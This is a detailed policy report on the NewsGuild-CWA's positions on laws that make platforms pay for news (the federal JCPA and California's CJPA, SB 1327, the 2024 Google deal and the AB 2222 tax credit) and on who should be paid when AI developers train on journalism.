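# The NewsGuild-CWA's public policy positions on AI, journalism and technology platforms

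## On what terms does the NewsGuild back laws that make platforms pay for news?

The NewsGuild-CWA is the largest union of journalists in North America. Its members work for national papers such as the New York Times, regional dailies such as the Idaho Statesman, and nonprofit outlets such as VTDigger. The union put its membership at about 17,000, in more than 220 organizations, in its December 2022 statement *America's journalists want the JCPA to support journalism jobs, not hedge funds*. Its regional branches, called locals, have their own presidents and sometimes lobby in their own names. One local, Media Guild of the West, covers Southern California, Arizona and Texas. The parent union is the Communications Workers of America (CWA), whose members also work in telecommunications, airlines and health care. Jon Schleuss, the national president, spoke for the union in Congress throughout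 the debate described here.

The union's policy work starts from job losses. In a September 2022 letter to senators (The NewsGuild-CWA, 2022), leaders of its locals cited a July 2021 Pew Research Center analysis that found newsroom employment had fallen 26% since 2008, and 57% at newspapers. The union blames the decline on Google and Facebook, which captured the advertising, and on the investors who bought the weakened papers and cut their staffs. It therefore wants the platforms to pay but does not trust the owners with the money.

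The main federal proposal for making platforms pay was the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, or JCPA. The NewsGuild came to insist that the bill include a spending floor, a rule that publishers spend a fixed share of the platforms' money on employing journalists. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions of the bill in 2022 and 2023, but neither included a spending floor.

### How the bill would have worked

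In the United States, competing companies may not agree on prices. American Economic Liberties Project's *Saving the News from Big Tech* traces the ban to Section 1 of the Sherman Act and argues that it locks in the platforms' advantage, since publishers matter to Google and Facebook as a group but have to bargain alone. The 2021 version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2021* (2021), did little more than lift that ban for four years. Publishers could negotiate together or withhold their content together, but a platform could still refuse to pay. In 2022 the Judiciary Committee replaced it with a much longer text that ended in arbitration. The U.S. Senate's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2023* (2023) kept the same steps:

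1. A publisher or broadcaster gives public notice of a "joint negotiation entity," and others have 60 days to apply. Two members are enough to form one. Each member has one vote, and the entity may not turn anyone away for size or viewpoint.
2. The entity notifies a platform that it wants to negotiate the price and terms of access to its members' content. Both sides must bargain in good faith. The members may jointly withhold their content in the meantime.
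3. If 180 days pass without a deal, an entity made up only of publishers can demand arbitration. Broadcasters get the talks but no arbitration.
4. Each side gives three arbitrators a final offer, and they pick one of the two without changing it. They may not subtract the value of the readers a platform sends to the publishers. The award binds both sides for at least five years.
5. An administrator pays out the money. Each publisher's spending on journalists in the previous year, as a proportion of its budget, guides 65% of the distribution.

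The exemption would have expired after six years. The bill covered only the largest platforms and excluded publications with more than 1,500 full-time employees. That left out the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, according to Axios' *Lawmakers debut updated news competition bill modeled after Australia* (2022). Newspaper chains could still take part because the cap applied to each paper rather than to its owner. David Cicilline, the bill's lead House sponsor, confirmed this in *Q-and-A* (2022) when Burns asked about Gannett, the largest chain.

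The model was Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of February 2021, which obliges platforms to bargain with publishers. Google threatened to leave the country over it and Facebook removed news from its service there, before both backed down. By August 2022 the code had yielded about $140 million, Axios reported. American publishers could not copy it directly because of the First Amendment, Poynter (2021) explained, so they used competition law instead.

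The NewsGuild liked the compulsory bargaining in the Australian code but little else in it. In *Testimony Submitted for the Record*, Schleuss (2021) told a House subcommittee that the code let companies decide how to use the money and that it set none aside for small papers or for places without a paper. He also complained that individual deals stayed secret. He wanted Congress to avoid all of these problems.

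### From a 60% floor to a 70% floor

Schleuss gave that testimony on March 12, 2021, two days after the bill's sponsors reintroduced it. He agreed with the publishers about the platforms, citing Senate committee figures that an advertiser paid $400,000 to reach 40,000 readers through the print Los Angeles Times, $5,600 through its website and $16 through Google search. He said the bill "could be helpful" but asked for changes. He wanted publishers to be required to put 60% of the new revenue into new jobs. He also wanted participating companies to be required to treat their workers fairly, a condition Congress had attached to many pandemic relief programs. Some of the money, he said, should go to smaller papers outside the chains and to start-ups in communities with no local news.

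In the union's own report of the hearing, *Congress addresses the local news crisis*, Schleuss supported the bill but wanted more job protections. That report may be the source of the simple version of the union's position, that it supports the bill. By June 2021, however, the union was refusing to support the bill until Congress tied at least 60% of any additional revenue to jobs, as Schleuss told Poynter (2021).

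The union "enthusiastically" backed a different bill, the Local Journalism Sustainability Act. The NewsGuild-CWA's *Journalism bill pushed by media execs needs improvements*, from February 2022, describes the bill as offering employers a tax credit of up to $25,000 for each local journalist in the first year and $15,000 in each of the next four. A likely reason for the union's support is that a publisher earns the credit by employing journalists, so nobody has to check afterwards where the money went. Under the JCPA, publishers would receive the money before they spent anything on journalists. In the same statement, Schleuss said media companies should get no antitrust exemption unless the law made them spend the proceeds on their newsrooms.

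In July 2022, he told members in The NewsGuild-CWA's *Newsletter* that the union was still working with legislators and publishers on improvements. He welcomed the prospect of more money for the industry but said he would stay cautious until he had guarantees.

The draft that senators released in late August did not include the NewsGuild's terms. On September 7, five local presidents and ten bargaining unit leaders wrote to the Judiciary Committee that nothing in the draft tied payments to hiring or required publishers to spend the money on journalism. The public would have no way to see how much the chains received. The 65% weighting applied only after arbitration, so it would not apply to a publisher that settled with a platform.

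The economist Hal Singer defended the weighting in testimony to Canadian legislators, published on openparliament.ca, arguing that papers that shed journalists would lose part of their share. That incentive is real but weaker than it sounds, because the Senate text measures spending on journalists against the publisher's whole budget. If a paper spends $3 million of its $10 million budget on journalists and its owner halves spending in every department, the ratio is still 30%.

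The committee approved the bill 15 to 7 later in September, according to Radio Online's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act Introduced*. By then Senator Alex Padilla of California, citing the locals' concerns, had secured one of the changes they sought, a requirement that publishers report each year how much they received and estimate how much of it went to journalists. The national union called for more in its *America’s journalists want Congress to prioritize saving jobs, not hedge funds*. Schleuss applauded the bipartisan effort but said the bill still did nothing to ensure that the money would be used to keep or hire journalists.

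The union explained its position most clearly in the December 2022 statement, when Congress seemed close to passing the bill. It had taken no position for or against the bill but would support the House version, which it said required publishers to spend 70% of the revenue on journalists, made them disclose what they received and let nonprofit newsrooms take part. In 2021 Schleuss had asked for 60% to be spent on new jobs, whereas the 70% could also include pay for existing staff.

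The Senate bill, by contrast, became more restrictive toward nonprofits. The text the committee sent to the full Senate on November 28 admitted outlets owned by charities. About a week later, the advocacy group Free Press objected in *Congress Could Sneak a Bad Journalism Bill into Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2022) to a last-minute change that excluded them. Sue Cross, who led the Institute for Nonprofit News, called the exclusion "just nuts" in the institute's *Congress*. The union was therefore probably comparing the House text with this late draft, not the one the committee had approved.

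Supporters sometimes said the bill already required owners to spend the money on journalism, as the union wanted. Asked whether owners would do so or keep the money as profit, Cicilline told Burns in October 2022, "It is required." The publishers' association WAN-IFRA also wrote that the revenue must go into journalism. Both statements fit the House text as the union described it, but under the Senate texts publishers had to report their spending and could spend the money as they liked.

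By mid-2024, the NewsGuild and its parent union, the CWA, had taken a joint position. The NewsGuild wrote on its legislation page that both would support only a version that earmarked "up to 70%" of new revenue for journalism jobs and required annual disclosure. Read literally, "up to" makes 70% a maximum, but this looks like loose drafting rather than a retreat, because the NewsGuild had asked for a minimum since 2021.

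### The case against the chains

Gannett is the union's main example. According to the locals' letter, the company fired roughly 400 workers in August 2022 and eliminated another 400 open positions. Six months earlier it had authorized a $100 million stock buyback, helped by a $50 million loan. Its chief executive, Michael Reed, reported compensation of $7,741,052 for 2021, about 160 times the median Gannett employee's $48,419. Meanwhile, the company ran advertisements or editorials for the JCPA in more than 150 of its papers.

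The signatories also thought Gannett was hypocritical to ask for collective bargaining rights. Media Guild of the West alone had almost a dozen charges pending against the company at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector bargaining law. Journalists at Gannett's Arizona Republic had spent nearly 1,000 days negotiating a first contract.

Schleuss testified that employment had fallen by more than 75% since 2012 at twelve papers with NewsGuild members owned by Alden Global Capital, the hedge fund behind MediaNews Group. At the Boston Herald, which Alden's chain bought in 2018, the number of workers the union represented fell from 108 to 25. Alden has since bought Tribune Publishing, owner of the Chicago Tribune.

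The Gannett figures are more reliable than the Alden figure because they come largely from the company's own filings. Alden's chain is private, and Schleuss's suggestion that it may have extracted up to $504 million rests on a guess. He tripled the union's estimate of one investment, in a pharmacy chain.

The layoffs alone don't settle much either, because newspaper advertising revenue fell 70.3% between 2004 and 2018, by Schleuss's figures, and any owner would have cut staff. Publishers could fairly answer that platform money would relieve that pressure. But financial pressure doesn't explain the payouts to shareholders as easily. Public news companies had enough spare cash to spend $691.5 million on dividends and buybacks between 2015 and 2020, which Schleuss estimated would have paid 1,536 journalists for six years.

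Padilla took this argument into the Judiciary Committee. According to The NewsGuild-CWA, he pointed to Gannett's buyback and executive pay in the month after its layoffs, and told colleagues that even the disclosure rule he had won would not be enough. He said public shaming had not worked on Alden, as the committee's chairman, Dick Durbin of Illinois, knew from what had happened at the Chicago Tribune. The day before the vote, Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, had written to Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey about Gannett's papers there.

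### What publishers and opponents said

The publishers' argument was about bargaining power. Their main lobby, the News Media Alliance, estimated that Google and Facebook took roughly 60% of American digital advertising revenue and 90% of its growth. Its president, David Chavern, told Poynter that small publishers needed the law most. In Australia, some larger publishers already had deals with Google before the code passed, but small ones had no other way to get a deal. The National Newspaper Association, whose members are mostly small papers, also supported the bill. But its public policy director, Tonda Rush, told Poynter that outlets with larger audiences would get more of the money, a worry Schleuss had already raised.

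Technology companies attacked the exemption itself. After the committee vote, Eggerton's *Big Tech* quoted Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association as saying the bill would create a media "cartel" and impose link taxes and "must-carry" obligations on platforms. In a June letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) objected that the bill singled out companies by market value and number of users.

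The worry about cartels had a precedent. In 1970 Congress let competing newspapers fix prices together when one of them was failing. Shah recalls in *The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act* that the New York Times and others feared this antitrust immunity would shield established papers from newcomers.

Cicilline responded to the objection about links by saying that platforms would only have to negotiate in good faith and pay on fair terms. The U.S. Senate text put a price on "access," which it defined as acquiring, crawling or indexing content. Platforms would not pay per link, but the critics' label is still fairly accurate, because a search engine cannot link to a page it has not indexed.

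The arguments in the must-carry dispute are more evenly balanced. The bill excluded ranking, labeling and filtering from the negotiations, and its sponsors cited this in its defense. But it also let a publisher sue a platform that punished it for bargaining, for instance by lowering its ranking. Free Press argued that outlets spreading conspiracy theories could use such suits to challenge ordinary moderation. A platform with a good reason for demoting a publisher would have a defense, but might have to make it in court.

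Public Knowledge, a group that works on technology and copyright policy, added in a letter to senators, Public Knowledge (2024), that the bill undermined copyright law and entrenched the powerful on both sides. Sponsors could answer the copyright objection with a clause providing that nothing in the bill altered copyright. Public Knowledge also noted that supporters had begun to present the JCPA as a remedy for AI training on news. Finally, it complained, as the NewsGuild did, that the bill would do little to increase the number of working reporters. It concluded that Congress should drop the bill and use other tools, such as tax credits for hiring journalists. The NewsGuild also wanted those credits, but it thought a spending floor could fix the JCPA.

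Despite its doubts about the owners, the NewsGuild did not side with the platforms. When Meta, Facebook's parent company, threatened in December 2022 to remove news from Facebook if the bill passed, the union denounced the threat as a strong-arm tactic.

### What became of the bill

Meta made its threat because the bill seemed about to pass. On December 6, What Works' *A bill to force Google and Facebook to pay for news moves* (2022) reported that the JCPA was part of a must-pass defense package, despite opposition from House Republicans. Congress passed the defense act later that month without the JCPA.

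Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Kennedy reintroduced the bill on March 30, 2023. It had 18 cosponsors, nine of them Republicans, and the Judiciary Committee approved it that June without amendment, according to ProPublica's *S.1094*. Charity-owned outlets could again qualify. Publishers would still have had to disclose how they used the money, but they would not have had to spend a minimum share on journalists. The bill never passed the Senate, and BillTrack50 lists it as dead on January 3, 2025, the day that Congress ended. Its sponsors do not appear to have introduced it again. By then the argument over a 70% minimum had moved to a California bill, the CJPA.

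## Why did the union campaign for California's news bills and then oppose the Google deal?

The CJPA, or AB 886, would have given the NewsGuild the spending floor it could not get from the US Senate. The national union campaigned for it with two locals, Media Guild of the West and the Pacific Media Workers Guild, which represents journalists in Northern California. They also backed SB 1327, a bill to charge large platforms and spend the money on journalists' jobs. In August 2024 legislators dropped both bills in return for a voluntary agreement with Google. The unions had no part in the talks and opposed the deal. Google would pay far less than they had hoped, taxpayers would provide more than half of the new money for newsrooms, and Google would also fund an AI program that they feared would cost journalists their jobs.

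### The two bills

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks of Oakland introduced the CJPA in February 2023. The unions described its terms in a letter to state senators, published in The NewsGuild-CWA's *Group of unions show strong support for California Journalism Preservation Act*. Large platforms would pay news outlets a usage fee, set by negotiation or by an arbitrator. Outlets would share the money according to how many journalists they employed to cover California. Publishers with more than five employees would have to spend at least 70% of their share on payroll for journalists and essential support staff, and smaller ones at least 50%. Each outlet would also have to tell its staff how it planned to comply and publish a yearly report on its spending. Media Guild of the West (2025) later told the governor that the disclosure rules had been its idea.

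The letter to senators also argued that journalists get their share of the value they produce by negotiating with their employer, so if a platform captures that value first, the employer never receives it and the union cannot bargain for it. For example, if a newsroom's work brings in $10 million of advertising and platforms keep $6 million, the union can negotiate only over the remaining $4 million, however productive its members are. This explains why a union would help its own employer get paid. But the employer might not pass the money on, so the unions also wanted the 70% rule.

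Under Senator Steve Glazer's SB 1327, from February 2024, the state would collect a fee from companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon and use it to fund an employment tax credit. Platforms would make no payments to publishers. KQED's *Journalists' Union* put the rate at 7.25% of digital advertising revenue. The union expected the fee to raise $500 million a year, according to The NewsGuild-CWA's *Guilds Representing California Journalists Applaud Innovative State Bill to Fund Local News*. The credit was refundable, so an outlet that owed less tax than the credit was worth would get the difference in cash. Without that feature, nonprofits and loss-making papers would gain little.

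New York and Illinois adopted smaller credits in 2024, both with the union's support. According to The NewsGuild-CWA, New York's provides $30 million a year for three years. It covers half of the first $50,000 of a journalist's salary for up to twelve positions, or at most $300,000 a year per outlet. Another $4 million pays for bonuses of up to $5,000 per new hire. Illinois approved $25 million in credits. In Congress, the union backs the Community News and Small Business Support Act, a successor to the Local Journalism Sustainability Act. The bill's credit for each journalist is the same size, and small businesses would also get a credit for advertising in local media.

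### What the platforms threatened

Opponents called the CJPA a "link tax." Google argued that it sent readers to news sites for free and should not have to pay to do so. Its head of news partnerships, Jaffer Zaidi, told legislators in June 2024 that the bill was "profoundly unconstitutional" because it could force platforms to show content and then pay for it, according to The Markup's *California Tried To Make Google Pay News Outlets* (2024). Google also said the bill would disadvantage smaller sites.

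Platforms can also avoid a fee for using news by no longer carrying it. Meta threatened to do so the day before the Assembly was due to take up the bill in 2023. In The NewsGuild-CWA's *Journalist unions condemn Meta's threat to remove local news from platforms*, Matt Pearce, then president of Media Guild of the West, called this "a corporate bullying tactic." In April 2024 Google temporarily blocked California outlets for some users in the state. In response, the presidents of the national union and both locals recalled in The NewsGuild-CWA's *California's Journalists Call on Google to Stop Silencing Journalism on Their Platform* (2024) that a Google executive had told a legislative hearing the previous December that the company had "no desire to stop including news in Search."

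SB 1327's fee was harder to avoid because a platform would owe it whether or not it carried news. Google said instead that it might stop funding nonprofit newsrooms across the country. The Markup found that Google also spent more than $2.1 million in 18 months lobbying against these and other bills, more than triple its spending two years earlier.

Legislators had reason to take the threats seriously. Facebook had already removed news in Canada, and Nieman Lab's *Newsonomics* (2024) cites an estimate that local outlets there lost 58% of their engagement. SB 1327 also needed a two-thirds majority, and The Markup reported that Glazer shelved it in May 2024 for lack of votes. He must have revived it, since The NewsGuild-CWA recorded that it passed the Senate in June.

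### The August 2024 deal

Wicks announced the agreement on August 21. The table shows the commitments over five years, using Wicks's breakdown as Nieman Lab reported it.

| Commitment | Google | State |
|---|---|---|
| New fund for newsrooms | $55 million | $70 million |
| Google's existing news programs | $55 million | none |
| National AI Accelerator | $62.5 million | none |
| Total | $172.5 million | $70 million |

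News reports disagreed about how much Google would contribute to the accelerator, a program to help businesses, nonprofits and researchers experiment with AI and to build tools for journalists. TheWrap's *California Lawmakers Set to Scrap Legislation Requiring Big Tech to Pay* put the contribution at $12.5 million for the whole term, The Markup at $12.5 million a year, and ABC News' *Google agreed to pay millions for California news* at $70 million in total. The official announcement, Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Assemblymember Wicks secures agreement with State, major tech companies* (2024), gives a total of "nearly $250 million" but no figure for the accelerator.

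The figure is most likely $12.5 million a year, or $62.5 million in total. With that figure, the parts add up to $242.5 million, the total that both Nieman Lab and TheWrap reported. The Hill split the $12.5 million into $10 million a year for the accelerator and $2.5 million for AI research. TheWrap probably mistook a yearly sum for the total, and the $70 million looks like it comes from rounding the whole deal up to $250 million.

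Less than a third of Google's $172.5 million was therefore new money for newsrooms. Google and the state together would contribute an average of $25 million a year to the new fund, a twentieth of what the union had expected from SB 1327. The fund would pay outlets according to how many journalists they employed.

Schleuss and the presidents of both California locals signed a letter opposing the deal, as did officers of the CWA and its broadcasting union. In The NewsGuild-CWA's *America's journalists oppose California's backroom deal between AI companies and news bosses*, they objected that no organization representing journalists had agreed to the deal. They also criticized the use of taxpayers' money, the small sums from Google and the "vague" accelerator. Free Press, which had opposed the federal JCPA, also criticized this alternative, saying in *Closed-Door Deal Between Google, Gov. Newsom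 and State Lawmakers* (2024) that it shortchanged local news and the public.

Supporters of the deal argued that the bills were not going to become law. Wicks saw no way forward for the CJPA and told the Associated Press that the money was "better than zero." Governor Gavin Newsom had promised no tax increases that year, and some of the bill's backers doubted he would sign it. Julie Makinen, who chaired the California News Publishers Association, told The Markup that the deal was not what publishers had hoped for but was a start. Chris Krewson led an association of mostly small digital outlets, which had Google and Meta among its major funders. He feared that the outlets would lose their readers if platforms stopped linking to them.

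Ken Doctor, who runs a local news site in Santa Cruz, made the fullest case for the deal in Nieman Lab. He expected newsrooms to get $5,000 to $10,000 a year per journalist fairly soon. He thought payments of that size were too small to keep badly run chains in business. Doctor's site had received Google money, but his point about the chains addressed a worry the unions shared.

The supporters were probably right that the CJPA would have failed in 2024. But the deal's five-year total was not guaranteed, because the legislature had to approve the state's share every year and Google had promised its share only as a match.

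### Six proposals for changing the deal

On January 6, 2025, Media Guild of the West sent Newsom and legislative leaders six proposals for improving the deal before the next state budget. Pearce signed for the local alone, so the proposals are not necessarily the national union's policy.

1. California should impose a flat charge on large platforms and let them reduce it by giving to the newsroom fund. Each $1 they gave would cancel $1.25 of the charge.
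2. Large and corporate-owned publishers should get public money only if they have a current union contract or, where the staff has no union, pay prevailing wages.
3. Publishers that receive money should not hold a majority of votes on the fund's board, and unions should be represented there.
4. Public broadcasters should be eligible. The local also criticized the exclusion of commercial broadcasters.
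5. Startups run as worker cooperatives should qualify after one year and $50,000 in editorial revenue, half of what the CJPA would have required.
6. The state and the fund should have nothing to do with the AI accelerator. California was suing Google as a monopolist, and the local argued that the program would make newsrooms more dependent on the company.

The local called this the smallest Google journalism settlement of its kind in the world. By its figures, Google's first-year payment of $15 million came to about $0.38 for each of California's 39 million people. Google was paying about $70 million a year in Canada, or $1.75 per person, and an estimated $112 million in Australia, or $4.15 per person.

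The comparison with Canada needs two adjustments. Rebuild Local News' *How Big is the California Deal?* points out that the Canadian money also covers broadcasters and that publishers get only about $47 million of it. Google also says that it canceled other spending in Canada, whereas it would keep paying at least $10 million a year through its existing programs in California. With both adjustments, the figures are about $0.64 per Californian and $1.18 per Canadian. The gap is much smaller, but Google was still paying roughly half as much per person in California.

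The proposed charge was meant to raise more money without relying on the yearly budget. A platform that owed $50 million could instead give the fund $40 million, because each dollar given would cancel $1.25 of the charge. The charge was flat, so a platform could not reduce it by removing news. The local also wanted to stop publishers from courting the politicians who controlled their subsidy. It had heard of at least one legislator who opposed the 2024 bills because the Los Angeles Times would benefit. The proposal's main weakness was that legislators would have had to pass a new charge on the same companies that had just defeated SB 1327.

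### The trouble with a spending floor

In its second proposal, the local was willing to give up the 70% rule it had fought for. Pearce wrote that the "innate fungibility of cash" made such a rule "an imperfect solution at best." Money is fungible when one dollar can replace another. For example, a publisher that already spends $10 million a year on journalists and receives $2 million from platforms would have to spend $1.4 million of the platform money on newsroom payroll. It could count $1.4 million of its existing payroll toward that requirement, which would free $1.4 million of its own revenue. With the $600,000 that the rule leaves unrestricted, it could then pay shareholders $2 million and still comply, without hiring anyone or raising anyone's pay.

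The union's main demand has a serious flaw, because a floor on total spending does little when payroll is already much larger than the subsidy. A rule requiring publishers to spend more than they had the year before would work better. Schleuss's original request in 2021, that the money pay for new jobs, came closer to that. The CJPA's formula for sharing the money offered some protection, since a publisher that cut journalists would lose part of its share.

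The local thought union contracts and prevailing wages would be easier to check than where the money went, because the union could confirm that a contract was in force. The condition would have applied to employers with more than 50 journalists and to smaller papers owned by groups such as Alden, Gannett and McClatchy. Most of them already had unions, but negotiations often dragged on, and the condition would have given owners a financial reason to settle. The Los Angeles Times newsroom had worked without a contract since 2022, and journalists at Alden's Southern California papers had bargained for three years before getting their first one.

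The prevailing-wage rule for employers without a union would keep the state from subsidizing companies that pay less than their unionized competitors. The first condition would clearly give the union more leverage in negotiations, and publishers could object to it for that reason. It also would not guarantee more jobs, because an owner can sign a contract and still shrink the newsroom. The local therefore wanted to keep the public spending reports and the payments per journalist.

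### What the state and Google paid

The deal began to shrink within a year. In May 2025, with California facing a $12 billion deficit, Newsom proposed cutting the state's first contribution from $30 million to $10 million. A week later, Google's contribution fell from $15 million to $10 million, CalMatters (2025) reported. Newsrooms would get $20 million in the first year instead of $45 million. That month's official announcement, *Asm. Wicks Announces Partnership with State Library* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2025), does not mention the AI accelerator.

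The fund's planned administrator also changed, from UC Berkeley's journalism school to the State Library. A 2025 law then moved the fund to the governor's business development office (GO-Biz) as the California Civic Media Program, according to Rebuild Local News' *California Lawmakers Establish $20M Google Grant Partnership*. Newsrooms now apply for grants instead of receiving a set amount per journalist. A foundation runs the selection with guidance from an advisory board. GO-Biz's *California Civic Media Program* lists Julie Patel Liss, who signed the unions' 2024 letter against the deal, as a board member.

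The program announced its first awards in November 2026, more than two years after the deal. Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms* (2026) reported one-time grants of $20,000 to $250,000. Some of that money may not have reached newsrooms yet. The state has promised another $20 million, which Google will match, for 2027 and 2028, according to American Community Media's *We Actually Have Some Good News for California Media*. That would bring the total to $60 million by the end of 2028, compared with $105 million under the original schedule, which started in 2025.

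### The 2026 tax credit

California also returned to an employment tax credit on September 30, 2026, when Newsom signed AB 2222, the Community NEWS Act, by Assemblymembers Christopher Ward and Wicks. The credit applies to tax years 2027 through 2031, and Rebuild Local News expects the first payments in 2028 (*California's Community NEWS Act (AB 2222)*, 2026). An outlet gets $20,000 a year for each of its first five full-time journalists, $15,000 for each additional one and $7,500 for each part-timer. A new full-time position earns another $15,000. A newsroom that grows from three full-time journalists to four would therefore receive $95,000. The first-year credit for the new job would be $35,000, which equals the lowest full-time salary that qualifies.

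The refundable credit should bring newsrooms more than $200 million over five years. That is more than the new money the original Google deal promised them, but less than half of what SB 1327 was supposed to raise in a single year.

The NewsGuild supported the bill at both the national and local levels. In The NewsGuild-CWA's *California Legislature passes NewsGuild-backed local news bill*, Schleuss said Newsom "must sign this legislation." The union also said that both California locals had belonged to the coalition behind the bill since February. According to Ward (2026), in *Governor Signs Ward's Community NEWS Act*, Pearce had by then become policy director of Rebuild Local News, the bill's sponsor.

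The California Department of Finance opposed the bill, arguing in its *Department of Finance Bill Analysis* (2026) that it would mostly reward publishers for journalists they already employed. This objection resembles the fungibility problem. An outlet that had just cut its staff from six to four would still be paid for the four. The law also has no spending floor, and publishers may use the money as they like. But an owner who eliminates a full-time job gives up $15,000 to $20,000 a year, so the credit makes each job cheaper to keep.

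AB 2222 meets some of what Media Guild of the West asked for in 2025. Public and commercial broadcasters qualify, new outlets need only a year in the state before the tax year begins, and the law sets payments by formula. Rebuild Local News lists no requirement for a union contract or prevailing wages among the law's terms. The law also doesn't charge platforms for news. The state will fund the credit by limiting the tax deductions that public companies take for executive pay above $1 million, so Google and Meta will contribute only as other large companies do.

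## Who does the union say should be paid when AI is trained on news?

The NewsGuild wants journalists, not only publishers, to benefit when AI developers pay for news. A newspaper usually owns what its staff reporters write, so it can license their articles to an AI company without paying them extra. The union took this position in comments to the US Senate in November 2023, when few publishers had licensing deals with developers. In *Written Comments*, Schleuss (2023) asked for stronger rights for journalists to bargain with their employers over pay for their work and its reuse. He did not ask for a law requiring developers to pay journalists directly.

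### What Schleuss asked for

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators had invited Schleuss to an AI Insight Forum, one of a series of discussions on AI policy. The session covered transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. Schleuss's comments were mostly about bargaining over AI in newsrooms, and only one paragraph was about copyright.

Under US copyright law, a story that a staff reporter writes on the job is a work made for hire, so the employer counts as the author and owns the copyright unless the two sides have agreed otherwise in writing. Schleuss told the senators that employees therefore have no copyright claim over AI's use of their stories unless a contract gives them one. Freelancers generally own their work until they sign it away, but his comments were about employees.

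A union can try to win those rights in a contract, but labor law gives it little leverage. Employers must bargain over mandatory subjects, such as wages and hours, if the union asks. They may refuse to discuss permissive subjects, and a union cannot lawfully strike over them. Schleuss wrote that bylines are a mandatory subject, while copyright and revenue sharing are permissive. A paper must therefore negotiate over whether reporters can take their names off a story, but it can refuse to discuss paying them when it licenses the story.

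Schleuss said some NewsGuild units had won terms on copyright or revenue sharing, but he did not name any. Few AI deals existed at the time, so those terms probably covered older kinds of resale, such as syndication. They are therefore weak evidence that journalists already share in AI income.

Suppose a reporter writes a story for a daily paper, which pays the reporter's normal salary and owns the story. The paper later licenses its archive to an AI developer for $1 million a year, and the developer trains a model on it. The paper keeps the money unless a contract requires the owner to share it or the owner chooses to. If the developer copies the story without a license, the paper can sue, but any damages also go to the paper. Schleuss warned that employers could then use the technology to supplement or replace the people whose work had trained it.

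Schleuss wrote that workers needed "more policy protections" to secure their "rights to bargain over the compensation and reuse of their work." He did not say what the protections should be. The obvious one would be to make revenue sharing a mandatory subject of bargaining, which would require employers to negotiate over it but not to agree. He did not argue that training infringes copyright or propose a compulsory license, which would let developers use news without permission as long as they paid a set fee.

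Schleuss complained that the Associated Press, which had reached a deal with OpenAI in July 2023, refused to give its unionized journalists the details. They did not know how much of the archive OpenAI could use, or what the AP planned to do with OpenAI's technology. Employers have to hand over information that a union needs for bargaining, as Schleuss pointed out, but that duty generally doesn't extend to permissive subjects, which employers can decline to bargain over. Making revenue sharing a mandatory subject would therefore probably help the union even where an employer refused to share any revenue, because the union would have a stronger claim to see the deal.

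### The publishers and the critics of copyright

The News/Media Alliance, the publishers' lobby, did argue at the same forum that training infringes copyright. In *Statement of Danielle Coffey* (2023), its president said that developers had copied publishers' work without consent or payment and had gone far beyond fair use, the rule that lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes, such as criticism and commentary.

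Coffey gave two reasons why it should not cover training. The first was that models copy the wording of articles, which copyright protects, and not just the unprotected facts. The second was that chatbots compete with the articles by giving readers the news without sending them to the source. The alliance had also analyzed popular training datasets and found that they gave publishers' content 5 to almost 100 times as much weight as a general web crawl did.

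The alliance wanted developers to negotiate licenses with publishers, one by one or through voluntary collectives, and did not want government to regulate the market as a first resort. It wanted Congress to require developers to disclose the protected works they had used without permission. Coffey also wanted to stop developers from making a site's search ranking depend on whether it allowed training. The statement lists journalists among the people who do the work while developers "reap the rewards," but it does not propose giving journalists part of the license fees. The AP's own staff could not find out what the AP had sold.

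Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York, opposed the publishers' approach at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing six weeks later. In *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee*, Jarvis (2024) said journalists constantly learn from each other's reporting and reuse the facts in it. He thought the real question was whether AI should have the same right to read and learn. He noted that American copyright law did not cover newspapers until 1909, and that a 1792 postal law let editors exchange papers for free so they could reprint each other's articles.

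That history supports Jarvis's argument less than it seems to, because editors who took stories from other papers also supplied their own, whereas AI developers mostly take them.

His worry about access is harder to answer. He argued that if reliable news moves behind paywalls, the only free material left for people and machines will be propaganda, spam and lies. He also objected to compulsory licensing because sites can already tell crawlers to stay away, and he feared that big publishers would use copyright to disadvantage small competitors. Like the union, he distrusted chains controlled by hedge funds, but he wanted to support new outlets instead and did not discuss how staff at the old ones should be paid.

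In a letter to the same subcommittee, *Oversight of AI* (2024), Public Knowledge predicted that courts would find training to be fair use, and it thought existing law could deal with any chatbot answers that infringed copyright. It opposed a special copyright law for news because a change to fair use would affect every creator. It also relayed smaller publishers' fear that licensing would leave them behind. These publishers could block AI crawlers, but that might make them less visible in search results.

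Public Knowledge suggested a fee on large platforms based on their number of monthly users, instead of new copyright law, alongside the tax credits it already supported. The NewsGuild backed a similar approach in California with SB 1327. The two groups disagree less about how to fund newsrooms than their positions on the JCPA suggest.

### Would publisher licensing meet the union's aim?

Licensing would help journalists indirectly at best. The California unions had argued that staff cannot bargain for money their employer never receives, and the same is true of AI licensing income. Wages are a mandatory subject of bargaining, so a union that learns of a new deal can cite it when asking for raises. But it cannot insist on a fixed share of the deal or a say in what the publisher licenses.

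The sums may also be small. Public Knowledge cited a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI was offering publishers as little as $1 million a year. If a paper with 200 journalists gave them half of that, each would get $2,500 a year. That would be a decent bonus but would not make up for many lost jobs.

A publisher can also take the money and cut staff. Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024) lists Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, among the publishers that chose paid AI deals over lawsuits. According to Schleuss, an internal email at the company warned in the summer of 2023 that AI would lead to significant job losses.

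The same Axios story reported that eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital, the hedge fund the union blames for some of the worst newsroom cuts, had sued OpenAI and Microsoft. If they win, Alden will decide how to spend the damages. The JCPA's 70% spending floor was the union's answer to this problem, but Schleuss proposed nothing similar for money from AI companies.

A spending floor would reach newsrooms that have no union, while bargaining rights help only unionized journalists. A union contract would also normally pay only current staff, although an archive includes stories by people who have left or lost their jobs. But bargaining can address questions that a spending floor cannot, such as whether an employer may license stories to train a tool that will do its reporters' work. The union would probably need both to get what it wants from licensing.

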